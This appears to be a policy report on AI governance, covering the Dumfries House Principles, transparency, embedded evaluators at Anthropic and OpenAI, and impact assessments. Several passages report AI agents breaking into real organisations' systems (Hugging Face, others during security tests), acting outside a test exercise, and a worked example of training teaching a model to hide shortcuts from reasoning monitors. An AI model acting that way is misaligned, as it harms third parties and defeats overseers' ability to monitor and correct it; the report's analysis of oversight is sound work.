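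When a decision is reserved to a human, a person must make it before anything happens. A right of appeal means that the AI system may decide first, and a person reviews the case only if somebody complains. An appeal cannot undo a killing, so only a reserved decision offers any protection there. An appeal may be enough for a rejected university application, provided the applicant learns of the decision in time.

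The difference between allowing appeals and requiring a person to make every refusal matters most when there are many cases. Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 requests for medical treatment and refuses 1,500 of them, 200 wrongly. If one in ten of the patients wrongly refused appeals, and a doctor corrects every mistake that reaches an appeal, 180 patients still go without treatment. If a doctor has to make every refusal, the doctor can catch all 200 mistakes but has to examine 1,500 cases. Appeals take less of doctors' time because they rely on patients to find the errors, but the sickest or least confident patients may be the least likely to complain.

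A principle that reserves only refusals for human decision would let an AI system approve treatment on its own. That is sensible if a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval, but less so when the treatment itself is dangerous, as with a risky operation.

The fifth principle requires human accountability, and only "where stakes are ultimate". ABC News summarised the principles as requiring humans always to be in control of the technology, which is a stronger requirement. A bank's directors can be accountable for a trading program's heavy overnight losses even if none of them could have stopped it in time. Similarly, someone could answer for an OpenAI agent's break-in to Hugging Face's computers afterwards, but Hugging Face needed someone who could stop it.

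The right of appeal would need much more detail to be enforceable. For instance, a hospital could promise that any patient refused treatment after an AI recommendation can ask for a doctor who was not involved to review the case within five working days. That promise specifies who must act, what they must do and by when, and the hospital's records would show whether they had done it. The hospital would still have to decide which decisions count as "most consequential", because the principles leave that judgement to whoever applies them.

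### Participants but no signatories

Press reports differed on what the companies had done. According to Faisal's headline, they agreed to the principles, and Thesis9 refers to "signatories" and to companies that have put their names to the text. But Faisal also reports that the document has no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation says the people at the palace contributed to the principles' development, but does not claim that any company signed. It says participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies, as well as from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy.

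According to the organisers' own description, which is the better evidence, the companies took part in the drafting, and at least one, OpenAI, publicly welcomed the result. The companies and governments that signed the Paris Call or the White House Accord the same autumn did more. If a company later acts against the principles, it can reply that it helped with a discussion document and never promised to follow it.

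The principles offer values and limits that people can use to judge their choices when AI raises new dilemmas. The foundation states that it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The text also deliberately leaves open what AI might ultimately become, and what it would mean for people's sense of themselves if humans were no longer the only source of advanced intelligence. There are no penalties for ignoring the principles, and no body checks whether companies comply.

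*The Times* called the document the "Machina Carta", after Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the power of the English king. Unlike the new document, Magna Carta included a means of enforcement, which allowed twenty-five barons to seize the king's castles if he broke its terms. The pope still annulled the charter ten weeks later, so an enforcement clause does not guarantee that an agreement will last.

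### How drafting shapes the wording

Other groups have pursued the same aims in different ways. An expert group prepared the OECD's principles for governments to adopt, and the leaders of the G7 issued a code for developers. Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, wrote the demand in the 2023 open letter and then collected signatures for it.

| | Dumfries House Principles | OECD principles | G7 code | Open letter of 2023 |
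|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | Companies and governments in general | Governments, and anyone with an active role in an AI system's life | Developers of the most advanced systems | All AI laboratories, and governments if the laboratories refuse |
| Transparency | AI should be transparent by design | People should know when they are interacting with AI | Developers should report on each significant release | The pause should be public and verifiable |
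| Benefit | Fair shares of benefits and burdens | Inclusive growth and well-being | Priority for climate, health and education | No powerful systems until people are confident the effects will be positive |
| Human control | Human accountability where stakes are ultimate | Ways to override, repair or retire a harmful system | No action on overriding or stopping a system | No powerful systems until people are confident the risks are manageable |
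| Would it halt development? | No | No | No | Yes, for at least six months, for systems more powerful than GPT-4 |

Of the four, only the open letter would have made anyone stop work on a particular date. Its drafters did not need the agreement of the companies whose work they wanted to halt, so they could ask for a great deal but had no means of getting it. The laboratories continued training their models.

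When a group drafts principles by consensus, any participant can object to a sentence, so only those that nobody minds enough to block survive. Suppose three companies would accept delays of at most one week, one month and six months, respectively, before releasing a new model. The longest delay they can all accept is one week. To avoid settling for so little, they can agree on "prudence" instead, which sounds more demanding than a one-week delay but which each company can interpret in its own way.

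This can happen without bad faith, and governments do it as well as companies. The 193 governments that adopted UNESCO's recommendation also made its application voluntary. A single organisation writing for itself can be more exact. For example, a draft code from Microsoft requires the company's own models to accept shutdown. Leaving companies out does not guarantee a stronger text, since the G7's code has less on human control than the Dumfries House Principles do.

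Companies that help draft principles bring knowledge that other drafters may lack. Their engineers know which safeguards already work, how much a test costs and which well-meant rules would be impossible to follow. The companies also have products to sell, and the claim that AI is an essential engine of human progress, which comes first on the list, is useful to them. But a government hoping for economic growth might have wanted the same sentence, so readers cannot tell from the wording alone who put it there.

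The passage on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, shows how participants' knowledge can mix with their interests. According to Thesis9, the document acknowledges growing local opposition to data centres and warns that infrastructure may be environmentally or politically unsustainable if it damages the environment or if companies build it without involving the community. Several of the companies that took part build or supply data centres, so the warning is a concession. It is also sound commercial advice, because local opposition can block construction.

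The King, as host, also influenced the principles. He has campaigned on the environment for decades and has a philosophy of "harmony", a balance between modern society and the natural world. At the September meeting he argued that people should judge any innovation by its place in "the wider systems upon which we all depend". The finished principles include service to the environment alongside service to people. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), a statement from the King's Foundation, also stresses the importance of drawing on the wisdom of the natural world and on knowledge from different communities and cultures.

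### Praise and objections

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, called the principles "timely", and Hassabis called them an "important initiative". Hassabis values them for going "beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by and how countries should work together, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). He also thinks technologists should not settle those questions alone.

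Hassabis went further than the principles on one point, saying that researchers need time and space "to get the science right", that the window for doing so is shrinking, and that safety and security research needs about ten times as much money and talent. Outsiders could check a company's progress towards a tenfold increase if it published its spending, but they have no comparable way to check its prudence.

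George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with national governments, said that developers must let safety determine how fast they go and must keep people in control at all times. His statement too is stronger than the text he was welcoming, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI restarting its tests in July before it understood what its agents had been doing.

John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomes the principles but says engineers now have to turn them into practice. He wants people to be clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, to test, verify and monitor systems as they change, and to be equipped to intervene when something goes wrong. His short statement fills some gaps in the ten headlines, particularly on control, because being equipped to intervene means being able to act before the harm is complete.

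Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also welcomed the principles but doubted that companies should have so much say. According to Thesis9, he told the BBC that recent cyberattacks, and warnings that AI could soon undermine the encryption protecting online data, show that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. He also criticised governments for using incentives to attract AI companies while those companies warn that their products are dangerous.

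The objection gained some force that week because the US National Security Agency was urging AI laboratories to pause some of their research on cryptography, Faisal reports. That request concerned a particular kind of work and came from a government body with its own expertise. A laboratory would have had to decide for itself whether "prudence at the frontier" required the same pause.

The organisers had never presented the document as a substitute for law. James Arroyo, the foundation's director, called its publication "the beginning not the end of the AI story" and described the principles as a framework to guide choices. The King said that they could never be the final word on such a fast-moving subject. He also called for their "more rapid and practical implementation", since there was "little time to lose". These replies answer the criticism that the principles are incomplete, but not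 Russell's complaint about who decides, because companies can still choose whether and how to put the principles into practice.

Thesis9 defends the document more modestly, arguing that campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote it back at the companies. That should work best for the specific parts. If a company that helped draft the principles sells a system that refuses people medical care with no human involved, critics can point to the sentence it ignored. They will find it much harder to show that a company has been imprudent or has shared the benefits of AI unfairly.

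Binding rules would have to come from governments. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who attended the reception, is pursuing a separate international agreement through the G20, whose presidency the UK takes over in January 2027. He wants world leaders to ratify it at their summit in Manchester that November, but has warned that waiting until then to act would be too slow.

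## Transparency: what is disclosed, to whom, and who can check it

The Dumfries House Principles call for AI that is transparent by design, but do not specify what should be disclosed to whom. A patient, a journalist and a safety researcher need different information about the same system and can use it in different ways.

| Audience | Usual form of disclosure | What the audience can do with it |
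|---|---|---|
| Users | A label or notice | Decide how far to trust the output, or ask for a person |
| People affected by a decision | A notice and an explanation | Correct an error or appeal |
| The public | System cards, risk reports and incident reports | Compare companies, criticise them or buy elsewhere |
| Regulators | Technical documents and incident reports, often confidential | Investigate, order changes or impose fines |
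| Independent evaluators | Direct access to models, data and staff | Test a company's claims and publish a judgement |

### Users

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the duty to inform people between the maker of a system and its deployer. Makers must design chatbots so that users know they are talking to an AI, and must add a mark that software can detect to any sound, images, video or text their systems generate.

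Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features, such as face shape. They must also disclose deepfakes (realistic but artificial images, sound or video) and AI-written text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest. They must give this information clearly, no later than the first interaction or exposure.

Under one of several exceptions, a newspaper need not label an AI-written article if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This is reasonable because readers can then hold an editor responsible for mistakes. But the rule does not define how careful the review has to be, so an editor who skims a page in ten seconds might claim the exception.

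Marking AI-generated text is harder than putting a notice on a chat window. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes one method. In simplified form, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before it chooses each word, and favours one half. A human writer, who does not know the key, uses words from the favoured half about 50% of the time. If 140 of the 200 words in a text come from the favoured half, the text is almost certainly marked, since fewer than one human text in a million would score that high by chance. But if someone rewrites half the words, the count falls to about 120, which roughly one human text in 350 would reach, so a teacher who checks thousands of essays could not safely accuse anyone on that evidence.

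A label shows users that an answer came from a machine, but it doesn't help them judge whether the answer is right. People may also stop noticing a label that appears on everything.

### People affected by a decision

A person refused a loan may never have used the AI system that scored their application, so a notice on the bank's own screens would not reach them. The AI Act therefore gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that seriously affects them is based on the output of a "high-risk" system, the Act's term for systems in sensitive uses such as credit, hiring and education. They can ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

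A decision can be explained without describing the inside of the model. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. For example, a bank might write to an applicant, "We would have approved this loan if your income had been £31,000 instead of £28,000." An applicant who actually earns £38,000 can see that the bank used the wrong figure.

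The bank has some choice over what to say, because several such statements can be true at once. The applicant might also have succeeded with smaller debts or a different postcode, so a bank that doesn't want to discuss postcodes can mention only income.

Explanations to individuals are also a poor way to find discrimination. If a bank wrongly refuses loans to 6% of reliable borrowers from one district and 12% from another, each refused applicant can receive a true explanation, but none can detect the disparity from that explanation alone. Finding it takes the bank's records of thousands of decisions, which its customers don't have.

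### The public

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing what the model can do, how it was tested and what problems were found. Some developers also publish risk reports, arguing that the danger from their models is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case on misalignment (AI acting on aims its developers did not intend) into eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This format lets critics dispute specific claims rather than the company's general attitude.

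Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Staff had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did, but the search missed some transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit evaluator, and then found a fourth case from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Readers could not have discovered the fourth case from the July report, and it came to light because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to an outsider.

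*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, compares how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models on which people can build many products. The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, that cover how a company built its main model, what the model can do and what risks it poses, and what happens after release.

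The average score rose from 37 in the first edition, in 2023, to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. In that edition, IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the best-known frontier developers came in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these frontier developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training, and about how people used the models after release and with what effects.

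The drop of 18 points may exaggerate the decline in transparency. The 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. For example, if ten companies average 58 points and three new ones score 15 each, the overall average falls to 48, even though none of the original ten has disclosed any less.

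A high score on the Index does not show that a model is safe, because a company earns the same point for publishing a terrible test result as for a good one. That is fair for a measure of openness, but it can mislead readers who want to judge safety. The Index also weights every indicator equally, regardless of importance. And because it focuses on companies' flagship models, a high score would reveal little about an unreleased model such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

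### Regulators

A regulator can demand documents that a company would not publish. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, and give it to the European AI Office on request. Developers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm must also report serious incidents. Several American states have also passed disclosure laws. Officials must protect trade secrets, so a company has less reason to withhold information from them than from the public. Unlike newspapers and researchers, a regulator can also order changes.

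If companies disclose information only to a regulator, the public has to trust the regulator to understand it. Few people have the skills to evaluate a frontier model, and AI companies pay them well. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so a regulator may depend on the same small group of specialists that the companies use.

Some governments also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that cannot forbid a release, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 attempts, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, a standard practice it has since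 dropped, so both organisations had something to explain. The institute published a report in August, and in October it and Anthropic published separate analyses together. Readers could therefore check each account against the other, which they cannot do when a developer is the only source.

### Independent evaluators

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release. These teams can see how a model responds to prompts, but not how the company trained it or how staff use it in their own work. METR had broader access in a pilot it ran in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

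In September, after the Hugging Face incident, Amodei promised to go further with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They can follow a model through training, see how the company makes decisions and question its staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun such work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Anthropic can require redactions to the team's findings but cannot veto them.

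Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access too, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results.
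- Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, will examine whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar faults.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although some will be published. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement looks more like contract work than assessment.

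The terms below come from the evaluators' announcements and, for METR's first assessment at Anthropic, from METR and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six weeks from early December | Six staff for four months |
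| Material | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | A handful of models, selected tests, and records of earlier runs | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, and staff statements that nobody has confirmed |
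| What the evaluator can say about those limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | What it asked for and what OpenAI refused | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation. If Transluce found an unreleased model with the same tendencies as the one that attacked Hugging Face, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an unredacted report, but it could not warn the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the arrangement "is not comparable to 'employee-level'" access. Transluce intends to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

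If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a month, the rule on staff statements allows Apollo to publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its limits "meta-transparency".

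Apollo soon used it. In early December, its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion on either of its main questions. Six people for four months is nearly four times as much work as METR put in at Anthropic, but the extra time does not help if Apollo cannot see the records it needs to answer those questions.

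Money and friendship also affect an evaluator's independence. METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, though the companies supply computing power or free use of their models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

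*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify a financial auditor, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the comparison is weak on this last point because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The charge that METR lacks independence is harder to reconcile with its record in 2026, when it repeatedly published conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic.

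### What the withheld evidence changed

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part about AI that automates research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought the report did not prove it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

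Seeing more evidence had the opposite effect in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version of the August report, before the new access began. They too thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

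The November findings concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that the work was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

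Both versions could be accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader of the public version might have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. Based on the private evidence, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

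METR's own estimate, based on data up to October, was also that progress was about twice as fast as before, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts, who might have interpreted it differently, will not be able to examine it.

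Earlier redactions had been easier to defend. METR (2025) found that the redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI were justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) applied four tests to the redactions in another report: how much the company had removed, whether its reasons were good, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing passages affected any of METR's substantive disagreements. That report had only five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property.

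The formal rules explain little of this. Anthropic had the power to veto the October review but asked for only minor changes, while under the later, more generous arrangement it removed most of the key evidence. A more likely explanation is that evaluators with deeper access see more secrets. If so, embedded evaluators may give the public better-informed verdicts but less of the evidence behind them.

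### Systems that are transparent by design

Readers can keep a copy of a published document, compare it with later events and identify any statements that turned out to be false. A system that is transparent by design, however, has to remain transparent while its developer retrains it, gives it new instructions and connects it to new tools.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers check this text for signs of cheating or deception, often with the help of other software. OpenAI's investigators relied on it heavily after the Hugging Face incident, although Tucker and colleagues consider it only plausible text.

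Training can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning a less reliable source of information. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from taking shortcuts that earn credit for a task without doing it properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not work. The developer penalises the model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. Before the penalty, the model takes 50 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and mentions 45 of them. Afterwards, it still takes 50 but mentions only 30.

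In this example, the model loses points whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, so it has learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, whether or not it takes them. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would think shortcuts had fallen by a third and might release the model with more confidence than before.

A developer could avoid this problem by never penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the finished model. They would need the training records, which only a regulator or an embedded evaluator is likely to see. An evaluator could also compare a model's reasoning with its work. In the example, a separate check of the 1,000 finished tasks would find the 50 shortcuts and show that the reasoning does not reveal 40% of them. The evaluator would have to repeat the check after every round of training, because the result may change.

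Apollo is supposed to assess four claims at OpenAI, including that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. If Apollo sees only part of one model's training, it may miss the stage at which the reasoning stopped being reliable.

### Objections and replies

Companies object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions protect its business, but there is also a safety argument for them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how close the race is can lead teams to cut corners, and published methods for faster research could help a careless rival. But Anthropic decides for itself which passages qualify. At OpenAI, an evaluator can take a dispute to the safety committee of the foundation's board, which is more independent than management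 but still part of the same organisation. A regulator or an agreed arbitrator could apply METR's four tests and would have less to gain from the result.

Security is a stronger reason for secrecy when a report would show attackers how to get round a safeguard. In that case, the developer can tell the people who need to fix the problem before publishing the details. METR proposed, according to PulseAugur's summary, that companies share sensitive findings with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of with everyone. METR also recognised that a company obliged to disclose the risks it finds may decide not to look for them. The remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure.

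The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report runs to more than sixty pages, and very few customers will read it. They can rely on expert evaluators, just as most shareholders rely on auditors and analysts to read company accounts. But AI evaluators have not had generations to agree on standards, as accountants have. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many open questions about both the science of evaluation and the independence of the people doing it. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team can run the same test and get the same result, readers have a reason to believe it even when they cannot see the underlying data.

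The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure may have no consequences. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold, but had no power to make the company act. Supporters of disclosure reply that it lets others act. METR's May review gave Anthropic reason to correct its report, and preparing records for METR revealed the fourth break-in. In both cases, the company had chosen to cooperate. The signatories of the White House Accord have also promised to work with outside auditors, but a company can still limit what an auditor examines. Apollo was free to tell the public that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assessment, and did, but could not make OpenAI widen it again.

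## Societal benefit: how it is defined and tested

Whether an AI system is worth having depends on what counts as a benefit, so even full disclosure would not settle the question. In AI principles, societal benefit can mean at least three things: that AI should do some good, that its benefits should exceed its harms, or that people should share the benefits and harms fairly.

### Three meanings of benefit

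The G7's code uses the least demanding meaning of societal benefit when it calls for prioritising systems that address the climate, health and education. A system could fit this meaning by helping some patients and still do more harm than good overall. The Dumfries House principle on fair shares is much more demanding.

Suppose a group of clinics starts using an AI system to book appointments for 10,000 patients. The 8,000 who book through an app now see a doctor three days sooner. The other 2,000, mostly older people who book by telephone, wait four days longer because app users take the earliest slots. The system does some good, and its benefits exceed its harms, since app users save 24,000 days of waiting in total and callers lose 8,000. But few people would call the result fair, because callers bear all of the harm and get none of the benefit.

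The clinics could reserve some early slots for callers. Suppose callers then wait no longer than they used to, and app users see a doctor a day and a half sooner than they used to. The net saving falls from 16,000 days to 12,000. A manager who wants the largest net benefit would reject this change, but one who wants fair shares would probably make it. Some people would still object that callers gain nothing. Fairness could mean that nobody ends up worse off, that everyone gains equally, or that the people who started worst off gain most.

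Adding up days also treats every day as equally important, although four extra days could matter far more to someone with an undiagnosed cancer than to someone with a sore knee.

### Impact assessments

An impact assessment is a written study, made before deployment, of whom a system may help or harm. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. In the United States, federal agencies follow memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate. British public servants have the UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025.

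| | Article 27 | M-25-21 | UK framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance | Federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI | Public-sector teams working with data or AI |
| What goes in? | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; who may suffer harm and how; human oversight; plans for when things go wrong | Expected benefit, data quality, possible effects on rights, costs, an independent reviewer's comments | The need the project meets, its social benefits, its data and the reasons for design decisions |
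| Who decides? | The deployer, which sends the results to a regulator | An agency official, who signs to accept the risk | The project team, with a named senior owner |
| Does a bad result stop deployment? | Not automatically | Yes, if the agency cannot properly reduce the risk | No, because the framework is guidance |

Article 27 concentrates on harm. A welfare office that wants AI to select claims for fraud checks would have to describe the risk of wrongly suspecting honest claimants and explain how they could complain. It would not have to show that the system catches more fraud than its staff do, so a harmless but useless system could meet the requirements. The office must notify the regulator of the results but need not wait for approval. The regulator can act against a dangerous system under other parts of the Act.

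M-25-21 requires agencies to state the expected benefit of any AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. They must support this with specific measures or a qualitative analysis, and compare the AI with the existing process. The comparison can reveal that a seemingly useful system would perform worse than the current one. For example, a system that answers 90% of tax questions correctly would be less accurate than the staff if they already answer 95% correctly.

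The memo does not, however, set a minimum benefit. An agency must stop using a high-impact system if it fails to follow the required practices, such as testing before deployment, or cannot properly reduce the risks. But if an assessment finds that a low-risk system is no better than the old process, an official can still approve it. The Biden administration's 2024 version was stricter, telling agencies not to use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks.

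In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) find more continuity than change between the two versions. The Trump administration kept the rule that agencies must comply or stop using the AI, but gave less weight to bias and equity. It also removed many education uses from the list that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including systems that influence admissions or determine access to educational programmes. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo and so may be inclined to see its influence in the replacement, but readers can check the comparison against the texts.

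Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. But MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the White House had recast these officers as "change agents and AI advocates" in a fact sheet. The officer who can waive requirements therefore also has the job of promoting AI. Pilot projects are also exempt if they are small, short and certified by that officer. This lets agencies learn from limited use, but the memo gives no specific limits on a pilot's size or length.

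Societal impact is one of the UK framework's seven principles. Under the framework, a team that cannot explain how AI would solve a defined problem should consider other solutions. Its principles can conflict. For example, collecting more information about people's backgrounds may expose bias but reduce their privacy. In such cases, teams should consult the communities affected and monitor the results. Some related duties are legally binding, including the assessment that data protection law requires before high-risk uses of personal data, but the team still judges societal benefit itself.

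All three arrangements leave the decision mainly to the organisation that wants to use the system. It usually understands the need best, but it may already have spent money on the system and announced it publicly. M-25-21 partly addresses this with an independent reviewer, who cannot have worked on the system's development but works for the same agency.

### Three trials of AI tutors

A trial can measure the benefit that an impact assessment predicts. In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets a tool. The groups should then be similar at the start, so the tool is a likely cause of any large difference at the end. Without randomisation, it is hard to tell whether the tool caused the difference. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor, in Arizona. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week with it scored higher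 than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, but the higher-scoring pupils may simply have been keener on maths.

Three randomised trials published in 2026 tested whether AI tutors help students learn. They report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

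| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it? | Google and its partner Fab AI | A University of Toronto economist and a consultant | The university's own researchers |
| Who took part? | 1,763 students in 12 schools | Pupils behind in maths in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors |
| How long did it last? | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
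| What did the comparison group have? | Ordinary maths lessons | Ordinary remedial maths, sometimes with other software | The same or similar courses without the tutor |
| Average effect | +0.26 SD in maths | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in maths | −0.37 SD in final grades in sections of the same course; −0.29 SD overall |
| Whose results changed most? | Students already strong in maths gained most | Gains were largest in the second year, when pupils practised most | Students who were the first in their family to attend university lost most |

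#### Sierra Leone

The trial in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) randomly assigned half the maths classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks students questions to help them work out an answer. Teachers used it in half their maths lessons. In those lessons, they introduced the topic, had students work in pairs on a shared device, and then led a class discussion. Sixty-nine per cent of the students reached the 12 hours of use the researchers requested.

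Google puts the gain over eight weeks at 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that a typical year adds only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data) from 0.03 to 0.49 SD.

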